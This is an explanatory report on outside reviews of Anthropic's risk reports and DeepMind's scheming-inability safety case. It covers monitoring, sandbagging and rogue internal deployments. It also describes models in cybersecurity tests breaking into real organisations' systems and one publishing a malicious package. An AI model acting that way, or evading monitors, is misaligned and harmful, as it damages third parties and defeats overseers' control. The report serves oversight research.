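The other disclosure was that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had been off for eleven months in Anthropic's exchanges with contractors, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a review by a security blogger, adds that Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier and that it retroactively worsened one of its ratings for chemical and biological risk. Most of the 133 million unfiltered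 exchanges presumably had nothing to do with weapons, so the figure measures exposure rather than harm.

In its first risk report, in February, Anthropic said it was judging the risk "in light of what we know about" its models' capabilities and its safeguards, but its information about the safeguards was wrong. An outside expert could have understood the report and agreed with every step of the reasoning without discovering that the filters were off. Somebody had to compare the company's account with what its systems were doing to find the error.

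This may have been more an engineering mistake than a failure of documentation, but a current record of which filters covered which users would have given Anthropic's staff a better chance of noticing it. The same applies to training data. If a company keeps a good private record of its data, its engineers can trace a dangerous behaviour to its source even though outsiders can't. Without one, they have to guess, and may remove the symptom while leaving the cause in the data for the next model. A missing record therefore directly weakens a company's own safety work, whereas secrecy weakens safety only to the extent that outsiders would have found something useful.

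A public document seldom shows which of these problems a company has. A one-sentence description of the training data could summarize an excellent internal archive, or it could be nearly everything anyone there still knows. Reviewers who can ask for the underlying records are much more likely to find out which.

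## Outside reviews that had access to a company's private information

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since 2025, each time with access to nonpublic material. METR is funded by donations, though AI companies also give it access to their models. It publishes its conclusions and an account of how each review worked, so outsiders can see roughly what the private material contributed and whether Anthropic changed anything besides the wording of its report.

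### The pilot report of 2025

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that the models Anthropic had in use in summer 2025 were very unlikely to commit sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes by itself and that contribute to a later catastrophe. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report and a draft critique by the company's own stress-testing team. It also provided sample data from its tests of the models' behaviour and the evidence it had used to decide that Claude Opus 4 was below its threshold for dangerous autonomy. The review took about two months.

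METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions on which METR's judgement would depend. One was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would hide a dangerous ability. Another was that training had not penalised the model for writing about deception or cheating in its reasoning. A model penalised for this might learn to leave its plans out of the written reasoning while still acting on them, and anyone monitoring the reasoning would miss them.

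Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible. The people at Anthropic who answered the checklist had apparently not known this before METR asked. Anthropic then revised parts of the report.

METR could check few of the other answers. It asked to interview employees who had not seen the completed checklist, to see whether their accounts matched it, but had interviewed only one by the time it published. That employee's account contained no substantial inconsistencies. METR also couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much the computing power behind its models had grown. A company that wanted to mislead METR could probably have done so.

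METR agreed with the main conclusion of Anthropic's report, that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. During the exchange, the number of significant issues in METR's review fell from 6 in an earlier draft to 3 in the published version, and the number of minor issues fell from 17 to 9. METR calls an issue significant if it creates real uncertainty about a claim but doesn't overturn the report's main conclusion. METR also asked Anthropic to summarise some redacted information about the differences between its models, and Anthropic added to its report a description of what it had shared.

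It is less clear that the review affected any model. METR had urged Anthropic to avoid unnecessary training pressure on written reasoning, and it called Anthropic's proposed steps for future models promising. Anthropic later explained in a system card how it had dealt with this pressure in several models. A better training method would improve safety, but METR does not claim credit for one, and the public was already using Opus 4 and 4.1.

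### Claude Opus 4.6 and the effect of private answers

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, from March 2026, covers a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic again shared the unredacted report, including five passages it had removed from the public version. It attributed four of the redactions to "intellectual property protection" and the fifth to "public safety reasons". METR had minor objections to these labels, pointing out that one of the four passages was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and that the fifth redaction also protected Anthropic's operational security. METR thought that publishing the five passages would do Anthropic some harm without telling the public much more about the risk, although Anthropic could have released part of one passage with fairly little harm.

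METR learned more by asking Anthropic about more than two dozen points. It then rated the report's claims about eight "pathways" to sabotage and four general claims about the model.

| Anthropic's claim | METR's rating of the reasoning | METR's view of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Little risk from deliberately poor safety research, poisoned training data or sabotage of government decisions (3 pathways) | Significant issues | Mostly agreed |
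| Little risk from targeted sabotage of safety research, backdoors in code, escape from the company, unauthorised operation inside it, or sabotage at other AI developers (5 pathways) | Sufficient | Agreed |
| Anthropic's training is unlikely to produce dangerous goals | Sufficient | Agreed |
| Tests found no evidence of dangerous goals | Sufficient | Agreed |
| The model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the tests | Significant issues | Uncertain |
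| The model's limits, together with the safeguards, make ambitious harm very difficult | Significant issues | Agreed |

METR rated the information as sufficient for all 12 claims but found significant issues with the reasoning behind 5 of them. It mainly doubted the tests of the model's goals, because Opus 4.6 may have recognised that the scenarios were artificial. If so, its good behaviour in them is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. All three pathways with significant issues depended on these tests.

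Some of Anthropic's private answers reduced METR's doubts. Anthropic had scanned the tasks it used in training for any that rewarded the model for seeking power. METR first treated the lack of detail about this scan as a significant issue, but downgraded it to a minor one after Anthropic described the results, some further scans and the human checks. Anthropic also said that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the tasks, but a basic human review suggested that these were no worse than the rest. METR dropped a separate issue about cheating after Anthropic told it that when the model cheats on a set of impossible tasks, it generally mentions this in its reasoning.

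Other answers made METR more doubtful. One experiment measured how well Opus 4.6 could carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic told METR that the experiment had methodological problems and that the model was probably worse at this than the report stated. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more inclined to expect unnoticed errors in the report's other experiments. Anthropic had also argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to have dangerous goals because it was similar to its predecessor, Opus 4.5. After receiving private details about the changes in training, METR thought the two models might differ too much for Opus 4.5's good behaviour to provide strong assurance about Opus 4.6.

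METR removed two significant issues and six minor ones from its review because Anthropic revised the report in early March. One was a complaint that Anthropic had not specified, in testable terms, what abilities a model would need for sabotage. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to update the public report to match. But the revised text still left out some of the private answers, so readers had to rely on METR's ratings for those points.

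All these revisions were to the document. METR also recommended changes to safeguards, such as extending the monitoring of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, from 10% to nearly 100%. In its account of the exchange, METR mentions no change to Opus 4.6 or its safeguards.

When METR tested safeguards directly, companies made repairs. Later in March, METR (2026) reported that a staff member had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems, and that Anthropic had since fixed some of the weaknesses. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) describes METR's similar test of OpenAI's internal monitoring, after which OpenAI reported wider coverage. These tests are better evidence of a safety effect than the reviews of written arguments because they led to changes in working safeguards, although nobody has measured how much harm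 the changes prevent.

### A faulty argument for an acceptable conclusion

In May 2026, METR published a review of the automated research section of Anthropic's February risk report. The review concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk. Opus 4.6 had become too capable for most of Anthropic's automated tests of research ability to be useful, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. The crucial question was whether the model, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

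METR found several problems with this survey. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 1% would have ticked the same box as someone who thought it was 45%. The survey's introduction also told staff that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached a capability threshold, and one label referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Five of the 16 initially gave answers that implied a more capable model, and Anthropic asked only those five to clarify. This could have nudged them towards the company's view, though METR saw no sign of strong pressure.

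Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold, but it told METR in correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different" and had counted the missing answer as a no. METR treated this as a significant issue in its original review, then removed it from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

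METR had missed this mistake in its March sabotage review. It questioned whether the follow-up had influenced people, but wrote that all five had changed their answers to negative ones. It learned otherwise only when it examined the survey again and received more details.

Despite these problems, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had substantially automated any dangerous field of research. METR said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. The March review had a similar weakness, since METR said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

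So METR's reviews corrected the argument without changing the conclusion, and they came after the public had started using the model. Public use provides reasonable evidence about whether a model can automate research, because users would probably notice if it could. But a company has to decide whether to release a model before this evidence exists. A regulator deciding from the February report alone might have had good reason to refuse, even though the model turned out to be acceptable in this respect.

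Nothing in the May review indicates that Opus 4.6 or its safeguards changed. METR recommended only better surveys and additional measures of progress.

METR's review also did not cover the February report's two sections on chemical and biological weapons. The Next Web reported that the filters against biological weapons that Anthropic had left off for its contractors stayed off until April 2026, when METR was midway through its work on the other section.

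### When the most important evidence is redacted

METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's next risk report, from August 2026, with very different levels of access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". For the section on automated research, Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, conducted about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

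METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain about this estimate, and would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. It reported that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and tell readers which important kinds of evidence it could not discuss.

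The five redactions in March had made little difference to METR's judgement, but here the public received a conclusion without most of the evidence for it. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. Other experts might therefore have reached a different conclusion from the same evidence, but they have no way to find out. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that he would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the assessment at all. He suggested that the US Congress should demand the full version.

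Access to private information also showed that Anthropic was less certain than its public statements suggested. The public version of the August report stated that AI was speeding up the company's research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above 2. From the private figures, METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was consistent with all this, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.3 or 1.5.

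In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, this time for the models Anthropic had on 15 July. However, it thought these models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. This finding didn't give Anthropic a specific fault to fix. It could affect safety only if the company or a government acted differently because research was moving so fast.

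### Who controlled what METR could publish

METR had more independence in its early 2026 review of four companies. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning. The companies also answered questions about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which the companies had no right to approve. METR said they "had no editorial control", as quoted in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. The companies received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

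The companies still had considerable influence. Any company could withdraw without public notice until it had approved the use of its private information. METR mentioned redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. It also admitted that it depends on good relations with the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

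The right to withdraw silently is probably the most serious of these limits. Companies with alarming results have more reason to withdraw, so the published reports could make the industry look safer than it is. All four large companies named in this report stayed, even though the finding was unflattering. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to shut down. METR presented the pilot as a way to assess this risk and did not list any repairs among its results.

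The table compares the terms of METR's assessments.

| Assessment | Private material | Company's control over METR's text |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage, October 2025 | Unredacted report, internal critique, test data, written and spoken answers | Could check for confidential information; changed nothing |
| Opus 4.6 sabotage, March 2026 | Unredacted report, internal critique, answers to more than two dozen questions | Could redact or veto; METR reworded one minor issue |
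| Automated research, May 2026 | Survey questions, internal review, monitoring results | Could redact or veto; redacted nothing |
| Four companies, May 2026 | Internal models, their reasoning, information on use and monitoring | Could withhold private facts or withdraw; no veto over the report |
| Misalignment, October 2026 | Internal version of the report | Could redact or veto; redacted nothing |
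| Pace of research, November 2026 | Private report, interviews, extensive internal data | Could redact private information; removed most of the key evidence |

Anthropic let METR publish harsh criticism in May even though it could have vetoed the review. But even an unused veto can affect a review, because reviewers may soften what they write. METR said in both the March and May reviews that it wanted to move to arrangements that let companies redact sensitive information but not block publication.

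### The cybersecurity tests that reached real systems

In July 2026 Anthropic discovered that some of its safety tests had been harming outsiders. In the tests, which an outside firm called Irregular had built, a model had to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the instructions said the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the machines connected. Models broke into the systems of three real organisations. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed.

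An outsider probably would not have spotted the misconfiguration beforehand. Documents would not have helped, because Anthropic and Irregular both believed that the tests had no internet access and would have written that down. When METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 before the model's release in June, it gave the model 38 of its own hardest software tasks and received a little extra information from Anthropic, but it had no reason to inspect Irregular's test machines. Even the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not detected the break-ins.

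An outsider with access to the test machines could have found the fault quite easily. Anthropic said that carefully checking every route to the internet before the tests began and monitoring the logs as they ran would have helped to reveal it. A reviewer could also have tried to open a website from one of the machines. Reading finished transcripts would have been less reliable. Anthropic's July search covered 141,006 test runs, of which 6 involved a break-in, so a reviewer who read 1,000 at random would have had only about a 4% chance of seeing one. The odds of noticing some sign of internet access were probably better. Access to the test machines would be outside-the-box access in Casper and colleagues' terms, but of a much more practical kind than most companies offer. Finding the fault this way also requires somebody to suspect that the description of the test might be false.

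A rival's public disclosure prompted the search. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its models had escaped from a test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. Two days later, Anthropic began checking its own records and stopped all its cybersecurity tests. This is some of the clearest evidence that disclosure can make AI development safer, because one company read about another's failure, looked for the same problem and stopped a harmful activity. However, the disclosure was a frank report of an incident, not an explanation of a model's design or a safety argument.

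In August, while gathering material for an outside investigation by METR, Anthropic found a set of transcripts that its first search had missed. They contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

When METR agreed in March that the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, it listed the main examples of misbehaviour it knew about. It didn't know about the fourth incident, in which an early version of the model had broken into real systems about two months before, because Anthropic hadn't yet discovered it. Knowing might not have changed METR's conclusion, since this version was unfinished and was trying to complete its assigned task. But in October 2025 METR had recommended that Anthropic put more effort into finding incidents, recording them and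 sharing them with reviewers, so that claims of having found nothing alarming would carry more weight. If Anthropic had done this thoroughly, METR might have known about the January incident when it did its review.

Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it described them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had apparently believed that everything they attacked was part of the simulation. By September it thought the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. When researchers replayed part of the Mythos 5 incident and made it clearer that the internet was real, the model mostly behaved as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The right remedy depends on which explanation is correct, because disconnecting the machines would prevent a repeat of the accident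 but wouldn't make the model less reckless.

METR's investigation of the incidents had broader terms than its reviews of the risk reports. Anthropic agreed to provide transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents, and to let employees share confidential information with METR. The agreement initially ran for eight weeks, and the two sides could extend it. According to The Decoder, METR thinks that such investigations should ask what "motives" led a model to misbehave and how training and the conditions of use produced them. The answers could help a developer change the model as well as its surroundings.

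Anthropic had already changed several safeguards before it signed this agreement. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), dated 31 August, describes a month of changes, along with what was still only a plan to work with METR. Anthropic had improved its monitoring, secured its test environments more tightly, and set conditions that partners must meet before running unreleased models without the usual safeguards. It later added tests for the behaviour seen in the incidents. In one test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic suspects that changes in training explain the improvement, but doesn't know how well these simulated results predict behaviour on the real internet.

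Outside testers found similar behaviour without relying on Anthropic's records. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute ran a cybersecurity test of Mythos 5 and saw the model exceed the intended limits in 9 of 43 runs. The institute had deliberately connected the test to the internet, as it normally did at the time, and the model's actions affected real people and organisations. This outside test revealed a serious fault, but it also caused some of the harm. The institute no longer gives models internet access by default in these tests.

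## An outside review that worked from a published safety case

METR could question Anthropic's staff and read unpublished material, but most outside experts have only what a company publishes. Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, tried to find out how much a review can achieve with that limit. They examined Google DeepMind's published argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend.

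### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "this model cannot hide its actions from the company's staff". Evidence includes test results and analyses. An argument is the reason the evidence, or a set of smaller claims, is enough to establish a larger claim. Engineers usually draw the case as a tree, with one claim about safety at the top and the evidence at the bottom.

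In Assurance 2.0, the method that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend, writers may build this tree from only five kinds of step. They can make a vague claim precise, replace a claim with one that implies it, split it into parts, calculate its value from other values, or support it with evidence. A step usually needs a "side-claim" stating the condition that makes it valid. If a writer splits "the system is safe" into claims about three components, the side-claim might be that the components cannot cause harm in combination.

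Bloomfield and Rushby also separate what a test measured from what people want to conclude from it. For example, "The model failed a test in which it had to cover its tracks" is a measured claim, while the useful claim, "The model cannot cover its tracks in real use," needs its own argument. To judge how well the result supports the useful claim, a reviewer compares how likely the result would be if that claim were true with how likely it would be if it were false.

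Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model that cannot cover its tracks fails the test 95% of the time, and one that has this ability fails only 10% of the time. A reviewer who is 50% confident that a model lacks the ability should become about 90% confident after it fails. But a capable model might fail on purpose, or because the test also requires some other skill. If capable models fail 60% of the time, the same result should raise the reviewer's confidence only to about 61%.

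Reviewers then look for doubts, called defeaters. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), the manifesto for the method, covers both rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to think a claim is false, and undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to think the evidence does not support it. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), reviewers must treat the claim a defeater affects, and every claim above it in the tree, as unsupported until somebody resolves the defeater. Reviewers can also combine several doubts into a counter-case.

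### DeepMind's argument

Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the safety case in May 2025, in a paper about tests of stealth and situational awareness. Stealth is a model's ability to get around oversight without anyone noticing. Situational awareness is its ability to work out and use relevant facts about itself and its surroundings. They concluded that the model could not cause severe harm when used inside the company, even if it was misaligned, meaning that it had goals its developers did not intend.

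The argument has two premises:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both stealth at the level of the best humans and basic situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

The first premise is that the model can cause severe harm only if it has both enough stealth and enough situational awareness. The second is that it lacks at least one of them. It follows that the model cannot cause severe harm. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise.

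For the first premise, DeepMind cited expert consensus that a model would need situational awareness. For the stealth requirement, it compared AI systems with employees. It reasoned that ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over their companies, so an AI system under similar oversight would need to be about as stealthy as those people.

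The second premise depended on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which reuses the tests, describes two of them. In one stealth test, the model works in customer support and can resolve more requests by breaking the rules, but a separate system occasionally checks for violations and penalises them. In one awareness test, a setting limits how much the model can write at a time. To finish its task, the model has to notice the limit and change the setting.

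The second premise is false only if the model has both abilities, so DeepMind could be wrong about one and still be right overall. If each set of tests had a 10% chance of missing the ability it was meant to detect, and the two errors were unrelated, both would be wrong only 1% of the time. But a model that deliberately did badly on tests, which researchers call sandbagging, would probably do so on both sets, and the chance of a double error could then be close to 10%. The first premise has no similar margin for error. If it is only 90% likely to be true, even perfect tests cannot guarantee more than 90% confidence in the conclusion.

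### What the reviewers could not find

Six reviewers each spent about one day a week on the case for three months, roughly four person-months in total. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified the intended meaning of the top claim before the project and could comment on a draft near the end.

One of Barrett and colleagues' main complaints was that DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" in the safety case. In another paper, DeepMind had described severe harms as incidents that "significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers therefore had to choose their own definition, a single incident causing more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties. They argue that nobody can review a safety claim properly without knowing which harms it covers.

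The safety case also did not describe the system in enough detail. The reviewers could not tell whether "AI model" meant the neural network alone or the network together with its tools, memory and monitors. They sketched a plausible system with eleven components, and DeepMind's tests had examined mainly one of them, the language model. The other components can supply abilities that the model lacks. For example, a memory that lasts between sessions could let the system build up knowledge of its surroundings, which a single-session test would not reveal.

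It was also unclear where the system would operate. DeepMind said the case applied to "internal deployment", but this could mean use within Google DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Android, Search and Gmail. A faulty change to Android could do more damage than one to a research project.

### Two accidents as counter-examples

DeepMind's comparison with employees relied on the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers found two accidents that seem to contradict it. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and lost more than $460 million.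 In both cases, a mistake got past the ordinary checks on a powerful system without anyone trying to hide it.

These examples work against the claim as DeepMind worded it, but less well against the argument it probably intended. Both were accidents, while a scheming model would have to introduce a harmful fault on purpose and avoid suspicion. Knight Capital's loss was also less than half of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm.

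The CrowdStrike case is harder to dismiss because a misaligned model that could write such an update would only have to make the fault look like an honest mistake. This probably requires less stealth than the best human saboteurs have. DeepMind could answer by showing that its release process would catch a fault like CrowdStrike's, but it would need evidence about Google's engineering checks, which no test of Gemini can provide.

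DeepMind had cited papers as expert consensus for the awareness requirement. Barrett and colleagues read them and found that they supported only the weaker view that situational awareness is relevant to safety and comes in degrees. One of the papers also discussed ways for a model to go wrong without any situational awareness, which DeepMind had not mentioned. The reviewers could check this without private access because the citations were public.

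### How much the tests showed

Barrett and colleagues rated how strongly the test results supported each claim, on a scale that ran from strong confirmation to disconfirmation.

| Claim about Gemini 2.5 Pro | Support from the tests |
|---|---|
| The stealth tests reflect what real scheming requires | Moderate |
| The model does worse than humans on the stealth tests | Moderate |
| The model lacks top human-level stealth in real use | Weak |
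| A model that fails the awareness tests lacks basic situational awareness | Weak |
| The model fails the awareness tests | Moderate |
| The model lacks sufficient situational awareness in real use | Weak |

The tests gave reasonable information about how the model performed on them, but much less about what it could do at Google. Nine of the eleven awareness tests checked nearly the same thing, whether the model would notice that it had to modify a configuration file to complete a task. The reviewers therefore counted the eleven as about three distinct tests. They thought two of the five stealth tests provided most of the useful evidence, and that some of the others partly measured skills such as planning and persuasion.

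DeepMind also had no evidence that the model had tried its best. This makes the reasoning circular, because a model with some situational awareness might recognise a test of situational awareness and fail it on purpose.

The ratings are the judgement of a small group. Barrett and colleagues did not report numerical scores because the inputs would have been too subjective. The two reviewers who did most of this work found it a useful discipline but said its outputs "were not directly useful".

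The team also wrote three counter-cases. The first is that behavioural tests alone cannot show that a dangerous ability is absent. The second is that DeepMind had not shown that human oversight would work on a system that acts faster than people and produces more than they can check. The third is that even excellent tests of one version of a model provide little assurance if the company changes the model without repeating them, or if managers weaken oversight under commercial pressure. These arguments imply that DeepMind had not ruled out severe harm from Gemini, not that Gemini would cause it.

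### What outsiders added to DeepMind's own doubts

The reviewers list 20 defeaters, or reasons to doubt individual steps, and mark 10 of them as doubts that DeepMind had already raised. For example, DeepMind had acknowledged that it had tested very few people for comparison, that an AI system might act too quickly for human overseers, and that commercial pressure might weaken oversight. The reviewers therefore roughly doubled the number of recorded doubts, although some are much more important than others.

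Several of the new doubts concern the system around the model, and they are examples of outsiders with different training, in this case safety engineering, noticing different problems. One is that a chain of individually harmless actions could add up to a harmful one without the model needing much stealth. Another is that a model with little situational awareness could still do damage if somebody gave it a powerful account or left a password where it could find it.

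DeepMind and the reviewers also disagreed about how to handle known doubts about the safety case. DeepMind listed its doubts and stated that the case should still hold in the near future. Assurance 2.0 requires a developer to refute each doubt or explain why the remaining risk is acceptable, and DeepMind had not done this. An outsider could notice such an omission without knowing anything about neural networks.

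### Flaws and missing information

Some of the review's findings concern flaws in DeepMind's reasoning that would remain even if the company opened all its files. Others may only reflect what DeepMind chose to publish. Barrett and colleagues do not sort their findings this way, but most fit fairly clearly into one of these two groups.

| Gap | Type | What could close it |
|---|---|---|
| The top claim covers all severe harm, but the argument covers only scheming | Flaw | A narrower claim |
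| The cited papers do not show that severe harm requires situational awareness | Flaw | Better support or a weaker premise |
| Most awareness tests check the same ability | Flaw | More varied tests |
| Nothing rules out sandbagging | Flaw | New experiments, perhaps on the model's internals |
| Severe harm has no definition | Perhaps unpublished | An internal definition, if one exists |
| The system, its users and its oversight are unclear | Probably unpublished | Internal documents and interviews |
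| The case cites threat modelling that it does not present | Perhaps unpublished | The threat modelling, if it supports the premise |
| The role of the case in the release decision is unclear | Unpublished | An answer from DeepMind |

Private access could have closed most of the gaps in the lower half of the table with little effort. Somebody at DeepMind must know which teams used Gemini 2.5 Pro and what it had permission to do. The reviewers spent part of their four person-months reconstructing this information. They write that with closer contact, they could have rejected the case early and asked for what was missing before continuing.

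Access could also have made the case look worse. Engineers in other industries normally keep a hazard log, a record of each danger they have identified and how they dealt with it. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had one. If it did not, the safety work itself was missing something, as well as the published document.

The reviewers could identify the flaws in the upper half of the table from the public paper alone. DeepMind had set out its premises and described its tests, so they could see which step failed and what might repair it. They could not have done this if DeepMind had said only that Gemini was safe. A company that publishes its reasoning is easier to criticise than one that publishes only a conclusion, and Barrett and colleagues worry that reviews like theirs could discourage other companies from publishing their reasoning.

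### Whether the case was research or a basis for release

The reviewers called DeepMind's safety case unusually explicit about its structure and weaknesses, and thanked the company for making the tests public. An earlier comparison of companies, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), also credited DeepMind with a high level of detail.

DeepMind's best defence is that the safety case may have been meant as research. Barrett and colleagues judged it by the standards for a decision to deploy a system, which make a missing hazard log a serious fault, but the omission would hardly matter in a research paper that introduces some new tests. The reviewers could not tell which kind of document it was, and they listed 14 purposes DeepMind might have had, from supporting a release decision to heading off regulation.

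The public record is mixed. Fortune (2025) reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro came out in late March 2025 without a model card. The safety case appeared in May, so outsiders could not have used it to judge the release, though DeepMind may have run the tests earlier. The later model card did cite the safety case. In the Gemini 3 Pro report of November 2025, DeepMind described this approach to misalignment as exploratory and said it had not tied the results to explicit criteria for accepting risk.

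Yet DeepMind relied on the same argument in that report. Outside testers had found that Gemini 3 Pro had "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". DeepMind replied that this was very unlikely to cause severe harm in the real world, because the model lacked enough stealth and situational awareness. It had solved 3 of 11 awareness challenges and 1 of 4 stealth challenges. By then DeepMind was using the argument to discount a worrying result about a model it was releasing, which is a good reason to hold it to a higher standard than a research sketch.

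DeepMind does not appear to have published a reply to the review, and there is no sign that the review led it to alter a model or a safeguard. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, adds a "tracked capability level" for stealth and situational awareness. It is dated 17 April 2026, ten days before the review. DeepMind could have seen a draft of the review by then, but there is no sign that the review prompted the change.

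### Whether the method made a difference

Barrett and colleagues conclude that a structured method such as Assurance 2.0 helps outsiders find important problems. Six people using it did find some, but they reviewed only one safety case and no second team reviewed it by another method, so the project doesn't show that they found more than they would have without Assurance 2.0. They also set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy. This is a sensible way to counter a developer's optimism, but a team with that aim will probably find fault with any safety case. Robin Bloomfield, who helped devise Assurance 2.0, was on the team, and some of the faults they list are departures from its rules.

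Liu and Yang knew the right answers in advance because they had planted the flaws themselves. Nobody knew them for this review, so we can't tell how many problems the reviewers missed or which of their objections a better-informed expert would reject.

The appendices allow a rough comparison between the first reading and the structured review. Each reviewer began by reading the case alone and writing down doubts. When the team combined these lists, they already contained many of the later findings, and the reviewers could already see that the case was incomplete. Reviewers with more experience of AI and safety assurance spotted more. This suggests that the findings depended heavily on expertise, and that the method mainly helped the team develop and organise what its members had noticed.

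The comparison is limited because Barrett and colleagues did not publish the individual lists, so readers cannot count the problems that only the structured review found. The reviewers had also studied the method the week before their first reading, so that reading was not a clean baseline. A better test would give several safety cases with planted flaws to experts of similar experience and randomly assign half of the experts to use Assurance 2.0.

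At the end, the team went back to their first doubts and found four significant ones that the structured review had not developed. One was that DeepMind had tested whether Gemini could scheme but not whether it tended to. The Future of Life Institute had made the same point the year before in a single line of a table.

That omission was partly deliberate, since a model that cannot cause severe harm is safe in this respect whatever its tendencies. But tendencies matter once the evidence that it cannot cause such harm looks weak. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports notably more scheming-related reasoning in Gemini 3 models than in Gemini 2.5. It attributes the resulting sabotage largely to models pursuing goals too single-mindedly and playing along with scenarios they recognised as fictional.

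### A wider critique of safety cases for AI

Other safety specialists think the problem goes beyond DeepMind. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI researchers use the term "safety case" but have adopted little of the practice behind it. In other industries, engineers are supposed to begin a safety case when they start designing a system and maintain it until the system retires. AI researchers mostly propose writing one after a model is finished, to justify releasing it.

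They illustrate the difference with aircraft. An aircraft is safe because engineers made many decisions during its development that reduced the danger, and tests are only part of the evidence for its safety. A typical AI safety case is instead based on testers finding nothing seriously wrong with the model. DeepMind's case fits this description, since almost all its evidence about Gemini came from tests of the finished model.

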